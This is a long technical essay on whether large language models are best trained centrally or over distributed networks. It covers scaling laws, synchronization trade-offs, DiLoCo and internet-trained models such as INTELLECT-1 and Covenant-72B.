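This lesson counts against several programs that sought intelligence from many parts, because people had to write so much of their content. Minsky worked out which agents a child needs for stacking blocks, the Semantic Web needed people to write ontologies, and Webmind's engineers fell back on grammatical rules. It doesn't count against Ray, who left the design of his digital organisms to evolution, or against Bollen and Heylighen, whose web learned from clicks. When Sutton listed "multiple agents" among the things researchers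 should stop building into programs, he meant simple ideas about what other agents are like. His argument is compatible with a system made of many agents, as long as it gets better with more computation.

Six days after Sutton's essay, Rodney Brooks, whose robot Herbert collected soda cans, replied with *A Better Lesson* (2019), pointing out that people still design a lot of knowledge into neural networks. For example, convolution applies the same small filter all over a picture, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognize a cat separately in each position. Sutton had allowed for convolution in his essay, but it does show that general methods and built-in knowledge are hard to separate.

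Sutton's argument favors big computations, but these could in principle be split among many separate models. The argument for a single model is that tasks overlap. Drafting a contract and explaining a tax form both take grammar, arithmetic and a rough idea of what people want. A general model learns all of that once, instead of ten specialized models each having to learn it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found some support for this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models on web pages and tested them on web pages, books and Wikipedia. Models that did better on web pages also did better on the other texts, and the gap in performance stayed roughly constant.

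### Two gaming cards against a thousand machines

Centralized training began on a small scale. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. The network had 60 million parameters and was too big for one card's 3 gigabytes of memory, so they put half of it on each card, and the halves exchanged results only at certain layers. Training on 1.2 million labeled photographs took five to six days. In the ImageNet contest, the right label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next best entry. The researchers expected to improve on this just by waiting for faster chips and more data.

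Volunteer projects did not lack raw computing power. Two GTX 580 cards running at full speed for six days could do about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. At its January 2003 speed, SETI@home did that many in under nine hours.

At the time, Google was trying a much larger and looser arrangement called DistBelief, which trained networks on thousands of ordinary servers (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012, *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*). The team avoided graphics chips because these gave little speedup once a model outgrew the chip's memory, usually less than 6 gigabytes. DistBelief ran many copies of a network, each on its own share of the data. Each copy fetched the current parameters from a central "parameter server" (a group of machines), computed a gradient, sent it back and carried on without waiting for the other copies.

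This made DistBelief tolerant of slow and broken machines, as volunteer projects have to be. Dean and colleagues admitted that little theory showed the method was safe, but they found it remarkably effective. DistBelief trained a speech network with 42 million parameters to the same accuracy as a single graphics chip did, in less than a tenth of the time. It also trained a network with more than a billion parameters, which set a record on a version of ImageNet with 21,000 categories.

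In a related experiment, Google used DistBelief on 1,000 machines, with a total of 16,000 processor cores, to train a network on images for a few days. Some of its artificial neurons learned to respond to faces, although none of the images were labeled. A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues reproduced this kind of result at Stanford with three servers (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). Andrew Ng co-wrote both the DistBelief paper and the Stanford paper.

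| | DistBelief | Stanford, smaller network | Stanford, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Processors | 16,000 ordinary cores | 12 graphics chips | 64 graphics chips |
| Parameters | Over 1 billion | Over 1 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Training time | A few days | A couple of days | About 3 days |

The larger Stanford network was 6.5 times the size of the biggest one that Google had reported.

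Coates and colleagues explained why they could not simply put graphics chips into a system like Google's. Suppose each chip holds a complete copy of a network with 250 million parameters, which take up 1 gigabyte. The chip needs only milliseconds to compute a gradient from one image, but sending that gradient to another machine over ordinary Ethernet takes at least 8 seconds. At 5 milliseconds per image, a chip would have to process 1,600 images between exchanges just to spend as much time computing as sending. (Later low-communication methods do let each copy work for much longer between exchanges.)

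The Stanford team used InfiniBand links, which carry up to 56 gigabits per second, enough to move a gigabyte in about a seventh of a second. They also split each neural network among the chips instead of putting a full copy on each one. Each chip handled one region of each image and fetched only the values it needed from neighboring regions. For the top third of the 11-billion-parameter network, one update on 96 images took less than 0.6 seconds.

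The two systems also used different processors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fast links. But Google's probably had more raw computing power. If each of its 16,000 cores did 5 billion operations a second, a modest figure for 2012, the total was 80 trillion, compared with about 12 trillion for Stanford's 12 graphics chips.

The larger network also did worse than the smaller one at detecting faces, cats and human bodies. Its best face-detecting neuron classified 86.5% of test images correctly, compared with 88.2% for the smaller network's best neuron and 64.7% for guessing. Coates and colleagues had made very large networks affordable, but they wrote that they had not yet found an algorithm and a design that made good use of the size.

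### Why training went back to waiting

Dean and colleagues had let their machines run without waiting for one another, so many gradients were out of date when they reached the server. The two-parameter network described earlier shows how this can make training overshoot. It predicts 1 when the right answer is 3, and its first training step raises the prediction to 2. Suppose four machines compute that step from the same starting parameters. If they synchronize, they average four identical gradients and the prediction moves to 2. If the server applies each gradient as it arrives, the prediction goes to 2, 3, 4 and then 5, which is as far from the right answer as it was at the start. Smaller steps would prevent this but would also slow learning.

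In *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (2016), Chen, Pan and colleagues at Google trained an image-recognition network on 40 machines. The typical gradient for the lowest layer was 39 updates out of date by the time the server applied it. They then trained a small network to read handwritten digits and deliberately fed it old gradients. Its error rate rose from 0.36% to 0.47% when the gradients were 20 steps old on average, and to 0.79% when they were 50 steps old.

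Synchronized training avoids outdated gradients, but every machine has to wait for the slowest. In a test with 100 machines, 98 of the gradients usually arrived within 2 seconds, but the last one did so only 30% of the time. The longest wait was 310 seconds. So Chen and colleagues added a few spare machines. In each round, the server used the first gradients to arrive and discarded the rest. They estimated that with 100 machines it was best to wait for 96 gradients.

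They compared both methods on the image-recognition network:

| Machines | Time to finish, synchronized with spares |
|---|---|
| 53 | 3 hours longer than unsynchronized |
| 106 | 6 hours shorter |
| 212 | 18 hours shorter |

The networks trained on synchronized machines were also about half a percentage point more accurate. Another network, which generated images, did worse when trained on 8 or 16 unsynchronized machines than when trained on one.

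These results favor tight coordination more as the number of machines grows, which is the opposite of what supporters of loosely connected systems would want. The survey *Communication-Efficient Distributed Deep Learning* (2020) describes a compromise in which fast machines may run ahead of slow ones, but only by a set number of steps. Even using spare machines depends on the machines being similar, with only a few slow at any moment. Home computers differ much more, and their owners switch them off.

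### Scaling laws

Once researchers could train larger networks efficiently, they needed to know how much better those networks would perform. They usually measure a language model's error by its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over a long text. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30.

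Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss followed simple formulas. When there was plenty of text and training time,

*loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ number of parameters)^0.076*

Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, whether the model is small or large. The network's shape mattered much less than its size. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, but noted that it must flatten eventually because the loss can't reach zero.

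A formula like this is a strong argument for spending money because a company can train a series of cheap models, fit a curve to their results, and estimate what a model costing a hundred times as much would achieve. Researchers had no comparable forecast for the swarms, agent societies and digital organisms of the 1990s.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to use most of their extra computation for larger models. With ten times the computation, they recommended making the model 5.5 times as large but using only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

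The DeepMind paper *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that Kaplan and colleagues were wrong to advise growing models faster than the text they train on. Training normally takes smaller and smaller steps toward the end, and the timing of this slowdown should match the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, which made models trained on less text look worse than they would have with their own schedules and contributed to the mistaken advice. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

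They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from astronomy to world religions, Chinchilla scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better in 51 of the subjects. The gains from scaling therefore come from using more computation and dividing it sensibly between network size and text, and the biggest network doesn't always perform best.

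### One model or ten?

Hoffmann and colleagues also published a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens:

*loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28*

The first term is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second is the loss added by a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text.

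This lets us compare one large model with several small ones. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly as many operations as SETI@home's machines did over the project's life. If ten groups each get a tenth of this compute, each divides both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens by √10, or about 3.16.

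| | One model | Each of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²² FLOP |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 22 billion |
| Training text | 1.4 trillion tokens | 443 billion tokens |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Penalty for limited parameters | 0.083 | 0.123 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.163 | 0.225 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 2.04 |

The difference of 0.10 means that the single model typically gives the actual next token a probability about 11% higher. For comparison, the same formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only 0.05 or 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's.

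The example compares the large model with just one of the ten, but the ten groups could combine their models. The simplest way is to average their predictions, which is called ensembling. If one model gives the right token a probability of 50% and another gives it 10%, their losses are 0.69 and 2.30, or 1.50 on average. The averaged prediction is 30%, which has a loss of 1.20. The loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the members' average loss, so the ten together would have a loss of 2.04 or lower. To match the large model, averaging would have to reduce their loss by 0.10.

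Ensembles can outperform larger single models when text is scarce. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), which trained models on the same text many times, ensembles of four had a loss 0.12 to 0.20 lower than larger single models. A model trained repeatedly on the same text starts to memorize its incidental details, but separately trained models make partly different mistakes, which averaging their outputs cancels out. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that, with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation, training more models and averaging their outputs eventually works better than making one model larger.

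This favors dispersed hardware, since the members of an ensemble don't need to communicate during training. But in the example each model trains mostly on text it hasn't seen before, so averaging has less memorization to correct. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) observed that even with limited text, nobody had worked out how many models to train with a given amount of computation, or whether an ensemble was the best use of that computation. It proposed a scaling law to answer these questions.

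Some results also overstate the benefit of combining models. *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (2025) estimates that loss would approach 2.21 for ever-larger single models and 1.25 for ever-larger groups of models, but it scores the groups as if someone always knew which model to trust.

An ensemble also needs more computation to run. The ten models have 221 billion parameters in total, so each answer takes about three times as much computation as one from the 70-billion-parameter model. Developers can reduce this by training a smaller model to imitate the ensemble, but they then have a single model again. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports an imitation model that was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of the benefit.

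### How reliable are the formulas?

The numbers in Hoffmann's formula were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colors of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the results worse. The published margins of error were so narrow that achieving them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. With the corrected numbers, the example gives 1.97 for the large model and 2.05 for each small one, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08.

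The main conclusion still held. Besiroglu and colleagues again got about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), using the same data, found that the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.51 and the best amount of text as computation to the power 0.49. Other errors have cost little by the industry's standards. Czech, Xu and colleagues found a bias in another popular way of fitting the curves in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), and estimated that it would have wasted about $1.4 million of computation on a training run the size of Llama 3's.

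Forecasts far beyond the data are much less certain. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for different curves that fit each set at least as well as the standard method's curve. When the curves were extended to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. A company that relies on one curve to plan a run hundreds of times larger than its tests could badly misjudge the cost.

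The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the computation needed to run the model afterward. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) includes that computation. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens for users. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text would reduce the total computation by 28%. Developers have gone far in this direction. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what Chinchilla's rule suggests. Very long training runs are justified for very popular models because a single run serves all their users.

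### The case in 2026

Developers have continued to scale up. Grok 4's training took about 850 times as much computation as Chinchilla's. According to Besiroglu's corrected formula, the best model for that amount of computation would have a loss of 1.86, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. This is a small improvement for so much computation, but the formula doesn't predict how much it would matter in practice. Chinchilla got a third of the questions wrong on a multiple-choice exam, and four years later a team of Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean.

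Some of that progress came from two newer methods rather than from predicting more text. Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers and let them work at length before they reply. Both methods fit Sutton's essay well, since the first is learning, the second is a kind of search, and both use a lot of computation.

The newest systems also support the argument that one model can apply what it learns on one task to others. For the Fermat proof, Anthropic used copies of one general model instead of training separate models for algebra and number theory.

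### What scaling cannot rule out

The main objection to this case is that it shows centralized scaling worked, not that the alternatives couldn't have. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local description of experiments that may not hold elsewhere. Kaplan and Hoffmann's laws describe transformers trained by backpropagation. Nobody has devoted 10²⁶ operations and a decade of engineering to an evolving population of programs, or to a society of agents that learn from one another from scratch. The available chips may also have favored some ideas over others.

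The Stanford experiment of 2013 shows the risk of giving up on a method too early. Its 11-billion-parameter network made size look useless because it lacked a better design and a better training task. A distributed method could be missing something similar.

Supporters of centralized scaling can reply that distributed methods had chances to improve with size. Ray spread Tierra over a network of machines, and his organisms still fell far short of the complexity he wanted. SETI@home had more than enough computing power to train AlexNet by 2003, nine years before AlexNet existed. But these examples are weak evidence about what a well-funded effort could have done, and nobody in 2003 had a method for training a good image recognizer on SETI@home's computers.

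The direct comparisons are stronger evidence, but they cover fewer kinds of systems. Chen and colleagues trained the same networks with and without synchronization, which showed how much loose coordination hurts training when the parts learn from a shared gradient. Their result doesn't apply to systems whose parts learn in some other way. Ant colonies, for example, do well with pheromone that is many minutes old, although no real or simulated colony has learned to write coherent text.

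## Can one model be trained over slow connections?

The machines in Chen's experiments sent a gradient to the server after every batch of images. Home computers can't do that with a large language model, because their connections are far too slow. Since 2023, researchers have found ways for machines to train one model together while sending hundreds or thousands of times less data. Several groups have used these methods to train models with billions of parameters over the internet.

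### Five thousand years of synchronization

Epoch AI estimated how long it would take to train DeepSeek v3, with its 671 billion parameters, if home computers synchronized in the standard way:

- The model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 rounds of synchronization.
- In each round, a computer sends one 32-bit number for every parameter and receives one back. That is 2 × 671 billion × 32 = 43 trillion bits.
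- At 60 megabits per second, this takes about 716,000 seconds, or 8 days.
- 235,000 rounds of 8 days each take about 5,000 years.

Adding more computers would speed up the calculations but not the synchronization, because each computer would still have to send and receive a full set of numbers. Even at one gigabit per second, synchronization would take more than 300 years.

Gray's 2003 measure, the amount of computing a job does per byte it sends, shows what would have to change to train one model over slow connections. Suppose a model has N parameters and each machine processes T tokens between synchronizations. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so each machine does 6NT operations. It sends 4 bytes per parameter and receives another 4, for a total of 8N bytes.

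*operations per byte = 6NT ÷ 8N = 0.75 × T*

The ratio of computing to network traffic depends on how much text a machine processes before it has to communicate. The size of the model doesn't affect this ratio, because computing per token and traffic increase in the same proportion as the model grows.

At rough recent prices, Gray's break-even point rises from 10,000 operations per byte to about 64 million. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. At Amazon's 9 cents a gigabyte, a dollar pays for moving about 11 billion bytes. For computing to cost as much as communication, a machine would have to process about 85 million tokens between synchronizations. That is more than DeepSeek v3's entire batch, which all the machines share in the standard method. With 1,000 machines, each would get 63,000 tokens, less than a thousandth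 of what it would need.

These prices could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and people with home broadband don't usually pay by the gigabyte. But measuring time instead of money gives a similar answer. An H100 on a 60-megabit connection has to do about 53 million operations per byte to spend as much time computing as communicating.

One way to give each machine more text to process between synchronizations is to use larger batches. This soon stops helping, because every gradient in a batch is computed from the same parameters, so extra text adds little information about which way to move them. The other way is to let each machine take many training steps on its own before synchronizing.

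### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind whose name is short for "distributed low-communication", lets machines take many steps alone. A "worker" in this method can be one computer or a whole data center. As Douillard, Feng and colleagues explained in *DiLoCo* (2023), each round has five steps:

1. Every worker starts with an identical copy of the model and has its own share of the text.
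2. Each worker trains its copy alone for, say, 500 ordinary steps, called inner steps.
3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the workers average these differences.
4. The "outer step" treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared model.
5. Every worker replaces its copy with the updated model and starts the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.0, and two workers change it to 1.2 and 1.6. Simple averaging would set it to 1.4. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked poorly, so their outer step also uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. As a result, a parameter that keeps moving in the same direction takes larger steps.

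The number of inner steps sets how independent the workers are. With one inner step and no momentum, DiLoCo becomes ordinary synchronized training. If the workers synchronize only at the end, they train separate models and average the parameters once, which gives worse results.

DiLoCo also avoids DistBelief's problem of outdated gradients. Its workers' copies of the model diverge during a round, but they all start from the same parameters, and the shared model doesn't change until every worker has finished.

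The main test used a model with 150 million parameters. After 24,000 ordinary training steps, eight workers each took another 64,000 steps but synchronized only 128 times. The table compares their result with other ways of continuing from the same starting model. Perplexity is another way to express loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

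| Training method | Synchronizations | Time | Computation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | None | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, synchronized every step | 64,000 | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| Eight workers with DiLoCo | 128 | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | None | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training with eight workers, while communicating 500 times less. A single worker that took eight times as many steps did best, since each step could build on all the earlier ones, but it took eight times as long.

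Synchronizing the workers every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The method also worked about as well when the workers trained on text about different topics as when they all trained on a random mixture.

### INTELLECT-1 on three continents

Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, in late 2024. Thirty contributors lent computers with eight H100 chips each, and up to 14 computers worked at once. The chips inside each computer synchronized at every step over fast internal links, but the computers synchronized with one another over the internet only every 100 steps, or about every 38 minutes. They also rounded each parameter's change from 32 bits to 8, a technique called quantization. Together these measures cut traffic by a factor of 400, according to Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*.

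| Location of the computers | Typical time to synchronize | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 96% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 86% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83% |

We estimate that each computer did about 390 million operations for every byte it sent or received, roughly six times the break-even level. If the computers had synchronized at every step with 32-bit numbers, each would have done only about 1 million per byte.

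The computers passed their changes around a ring, so one slow link delayed everyone. Internet connections sometimes slowed for no apparent reason, so a background program kept measuring them and looked for the order of computers that made the slowest link as fast as possible. Finding that order is a variation on the traveling-salesman problem that Dorigo's simulated ants had worked on. Training continued when single computers joined or left, but when 4 of 12 dropped out at once, the team had to go back to a saved copy of the model.

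INTELLECT-1 used its chips about as efficiently as a data center does. Its chips ran at 36% to 41% of their peak speed, and *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) gives 38% to 43% for the chips that trained Meta's Llama 3. But Meta did this with 16,000 H100s and a model 40 times as large, while INTELLECT-1 never had more than 112 chips.

The model's quality is harder to judge. On the MMLU exam it scored 37.5%, between LLaMA-7B (35.1%) and LLaMA-13B (46.9%), two older Meta models also trained on a trillion tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short description, it did worse than both. The models learned from different text, so these scores don't show how much DiLoCo itself reduced quality. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model from the same period trained with a similar amount of computation.

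### Sending only the largest changes

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the startup Covenant AI trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. This takes about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. In March 2026 it was the largest model that a group of contributors had trained from scratch over the internet.

Covenant-72B's workers sent only their largest changes, a technique called sparsification. They divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block:

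*(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) = 146 times less data*

The workers kept the changes they hadn't sent, reduced them slightly, and added them to the next round's changes, so a parameter that moved a little in the same direction every round would eventually build up a change large enough to send. Since the workers also took 30 steps between synchronizations, they sent about 4,400 times less data than workers that synchronize fully at every step.

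Prime Intellect had chosen who could contribute to INTELLECT-1, but anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join Covenant-72B. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with up to 20 in any one round. They earned rewards through a blockchain, which gave them a reason to cheat. A program called a validator tested whether each participant's changes improved the model on a small sample of text. It also checked whether the changes helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. If they didn't, the participant had probably copied someone else's work and got a negative score. The system also scaled down unusually large changes so that no single participant could dominate a round.

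Each round had 20 minutes of computing and, on average, 70 seconds of communication. Lidin and colleagues give a speed limit of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. If that limit applied to a participant's whole connection, uploading one compressed update of about 2 gigabytes would take more than two minutes, and downloading everyone else's would take several minutes more. The 70 seconds fits if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight chips, which would put the whole connection at nearly a gigabit per second for uploads and 4 gigabits for downloads, much faster than a typical home connection.

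Lidin and colleagues compared the resulting model with INTELLECT-1 and two models of similar size trained in data centers. The last four rows give the percentage of correct answers.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training location | Internet | Internet | Data center | Data center |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
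| Training text (tokens) | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (likely endings) | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B is roughly as good as the two centralized models, and it trained on little more than half as much text as LLaMA-2-70B. But Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in 2023, and developers have since learned to select better training text. Covenant-72B's training also ended with a small, carefully chosen mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled. Training Covenant-72B took slightly less computation than DeepMind used for Chinchilla four years earlier.

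### Training across Google's data centers

Google has continued to develop DiLoCo for its own data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes an earlier version, Streaming DiLoCo, which divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. This spreads out the traffic and lets the workers keep training while a fragment is being sent.

In Streaming DiLoCo, one broken chip could still hold up every worker. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google presented in April 2026, keeps the shared model in a central program called the syncer. The syncer collects a fragment from whichever workers are ready, averages the changes with more weight on workers that have processed more text, and sends the result back. A broken worker misses some updates and catches up when it returns. The design resembles the parameter server in DistBelief, which the paper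 cites as its inspiration.

Another experiment showed that the workers still needed some coordination. Google trained a small model on a mixture of faster and slower chips and tried three rules for the syncer:

| Rule | Share of time doing useful work | Average score, text | Average score, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight workers | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Update as soon as one worker is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
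| Update once one is ready, after a short wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

When the syncer didn't wait, it usually had just one worker's changes to use, and the model became much worse, especially with images. The short wait fixed this without delaying the workers, who kept training in the meantime. This fits Chen's finding that completely uncoordinated training does harm, but also shows that workers don't have to wait for one another at every step.

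*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares the training method of that name with conventional training. In a simulation with eight data centers, conventional training needed 198 gigabits per second between them, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84. In real training runs, models trained conventionally averaged 64.4% on a set of benchmarks, and those trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1%. Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization.

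Decoupled DiLoCo handles chip failures better than conventional training, but by less than Google's most dramatic comparison implies. Google simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that some chip failed every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88% of the machines' time on useful training, against 27% for a conventional system that stops completely whenever a chip fails. A conventional system that can drop the failed machines and carry on reached 58%. With 150,000 chips, the gap was narrower, with that system at 88% and Decoupled DiLoCo at 98%.

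Companies have a practical reason to want this technology. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that the largest clusters were outgrowing single data centers.

### The cost of adding workers

DiLoCo's results get worse as the same work is divided among more workers. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured this at Google by training models of seven sizes with one, two, four or eight workers. Each worker took 30 steps between synchronizations, and every model of a given size trained on the same total amount of text. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with full synchronization.

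| Parameters | Two workers | Four workers | Eight workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Training with eight workers did worse than full synchronization at every size, although it had done better in the 2023 test. The most likely reason is that Charles and colleagues carefully tuned both methods, while Douillard and colleagues had tuned only the outer step.

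The penalty shrinks as models grow. With two workers it disappears, and DiLoCo did slightly better than full synchronization in tests with 4 and 10 billion parameters. Part of this advantage is unrelated to distributing the work. DiLoCo with a single worker, which saves no communication, had a lower loss than conventional training at every size, apparently because of the momentum in the outer step. At 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo's loss was still 1.5% higher with eight workers than with one.

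These small percentages matter because reducing loss takes a lot of computation. Epoch AI calculated that going from one worker to eight has the same effect as training with 1.5 times less computation. If every further eightfold increase in workers has the same effect, 10,000 workers would need about 6 times as much computation as a centralized run (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2). This extends a pattern measured with up to eight workers a thousandfold, so the true figure could be very different, and it may be lower for large models. But the 2023 experiments also suggest that extra workers soon add little. Going from 8 workers to 64 took eight times as much computation and improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

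Covenant-72B's method has another problem with large numbers of participants, because each one downloads every other participant's update. With 20 participants, the downloads take about a minute. With 10,000, each participant would download about 20 terabytes per round, which would take 11 hours at 4 gigabits per second. Servers could combine the updates first, but that would make the system more centralized.

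DiLoCo therefore works best with a few large workers, such as Google's data centers, which can each hold thousands of chips. Home computers would have to split the work into many small pieces, so the penalty would be much larger. Each worker also needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model, which is why participants in Covenant-72B needed such expensive machines.

Despite these drawbacks, Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to limit internet training soon. It estimates that INTELLECT-1's connections could have supported a model eight times as large with stronger compression, and sixteen times as large if Streaming DiLoCo were added. Since a larger model also needs more text, this would allow about 250 times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 used, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 3% of what Grok 4 used, and nobody has tested all these techniques together at that scale. Whether anyone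 could gather enough chips for such a run is a separate problem.

### Splitting the model by layers

If each computer holds only a few of a model's layers, no computer needs enough memory for the whole model. For each piece of text, each computer runs its layers and passes the intermediate results to the next computer. During backpropagation, the error signal travels back the same way. These exchanges happen throughout every training step, so the computers can't simply communicate less often, as they do in DiLoCo.

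They also can't discard most of the data, because a small error in one layer's output affects every later layer. At 100-fold compression, the usual methods of rounding or dropping numbers made training fail. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compress the data this much without errors.

In a typical model used by Ramasinghe and colleagues, each token's intermediate result is a list of 4,096 numbers. Two coordinates are enough to locate a point on a flat sheet of paper, even though the paper is in a three-dimensional room. Similarly, they restricted some of the model's parameters so that 40 numbers were enough to describe each list after they subtracted a part that the next computer can look up for itself. The next computer can use that part and the 40 numbers to rebuild all 4,096 exactly. In their tests, the restricted model learned about as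 well as an unrestricted one.

They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 64 chips in North America, Europe and Asia, over links of 60 to 350 megabits per second. It trained as fast as the same setup in one region with links of at least 16 gigabits per second. Without compression, it was 13 times slower. The chips were Nvidia L4s, which are about an eighth as fast as H100s. Faster chips would need faster connections to stay equally busy.

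Larger models make the problem easier, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data it passes on but roughly quadruples its computation. In DiLoCo, by contrast, the ratio of communication to computation doesn't depend on the size of the model.

Splitting a model this way also makes it hard for participants to take a copy. Ramasinghe's employer, the startup Pluralis Research, wants contributors to be able to charge for the use of a model they trained together, which works only if none of them can leave with all of it. Someone could still try to collect the pieces by joining repeatedly under different names. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposed that neighboring computers regularly scramble the data that passes between them and adjust their parameters so that the scrambling cancels out. The model works as before, but pieces from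 different times no longer fit together. In tests on small models, repairing a stolen set of pieces by further training took at least 60% as much text as training a model from scratch.

### Reinforcement learning over the internet

The newer kind of training, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers, is easier to distribute. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that score above average more likely. Computers can generate attempts without communicating with one another, just as volunteers' computers played games for Leela Chess Zero.

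Attempts are also tiny compared with gradients. Suppose a model with 32 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens on a problem. This takes about 640 trillion operations and produces perhaps 40 kilobytes of text, so the computer does 16 billion operations for every byte it uploads. It must also download new versions of the model, which are much larger. At 2 bytes per parameter, each version is 64 gigabytes and takes about 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. But attempts from a slightly outdated version are still useful for training, so the computer can keep working during the download.

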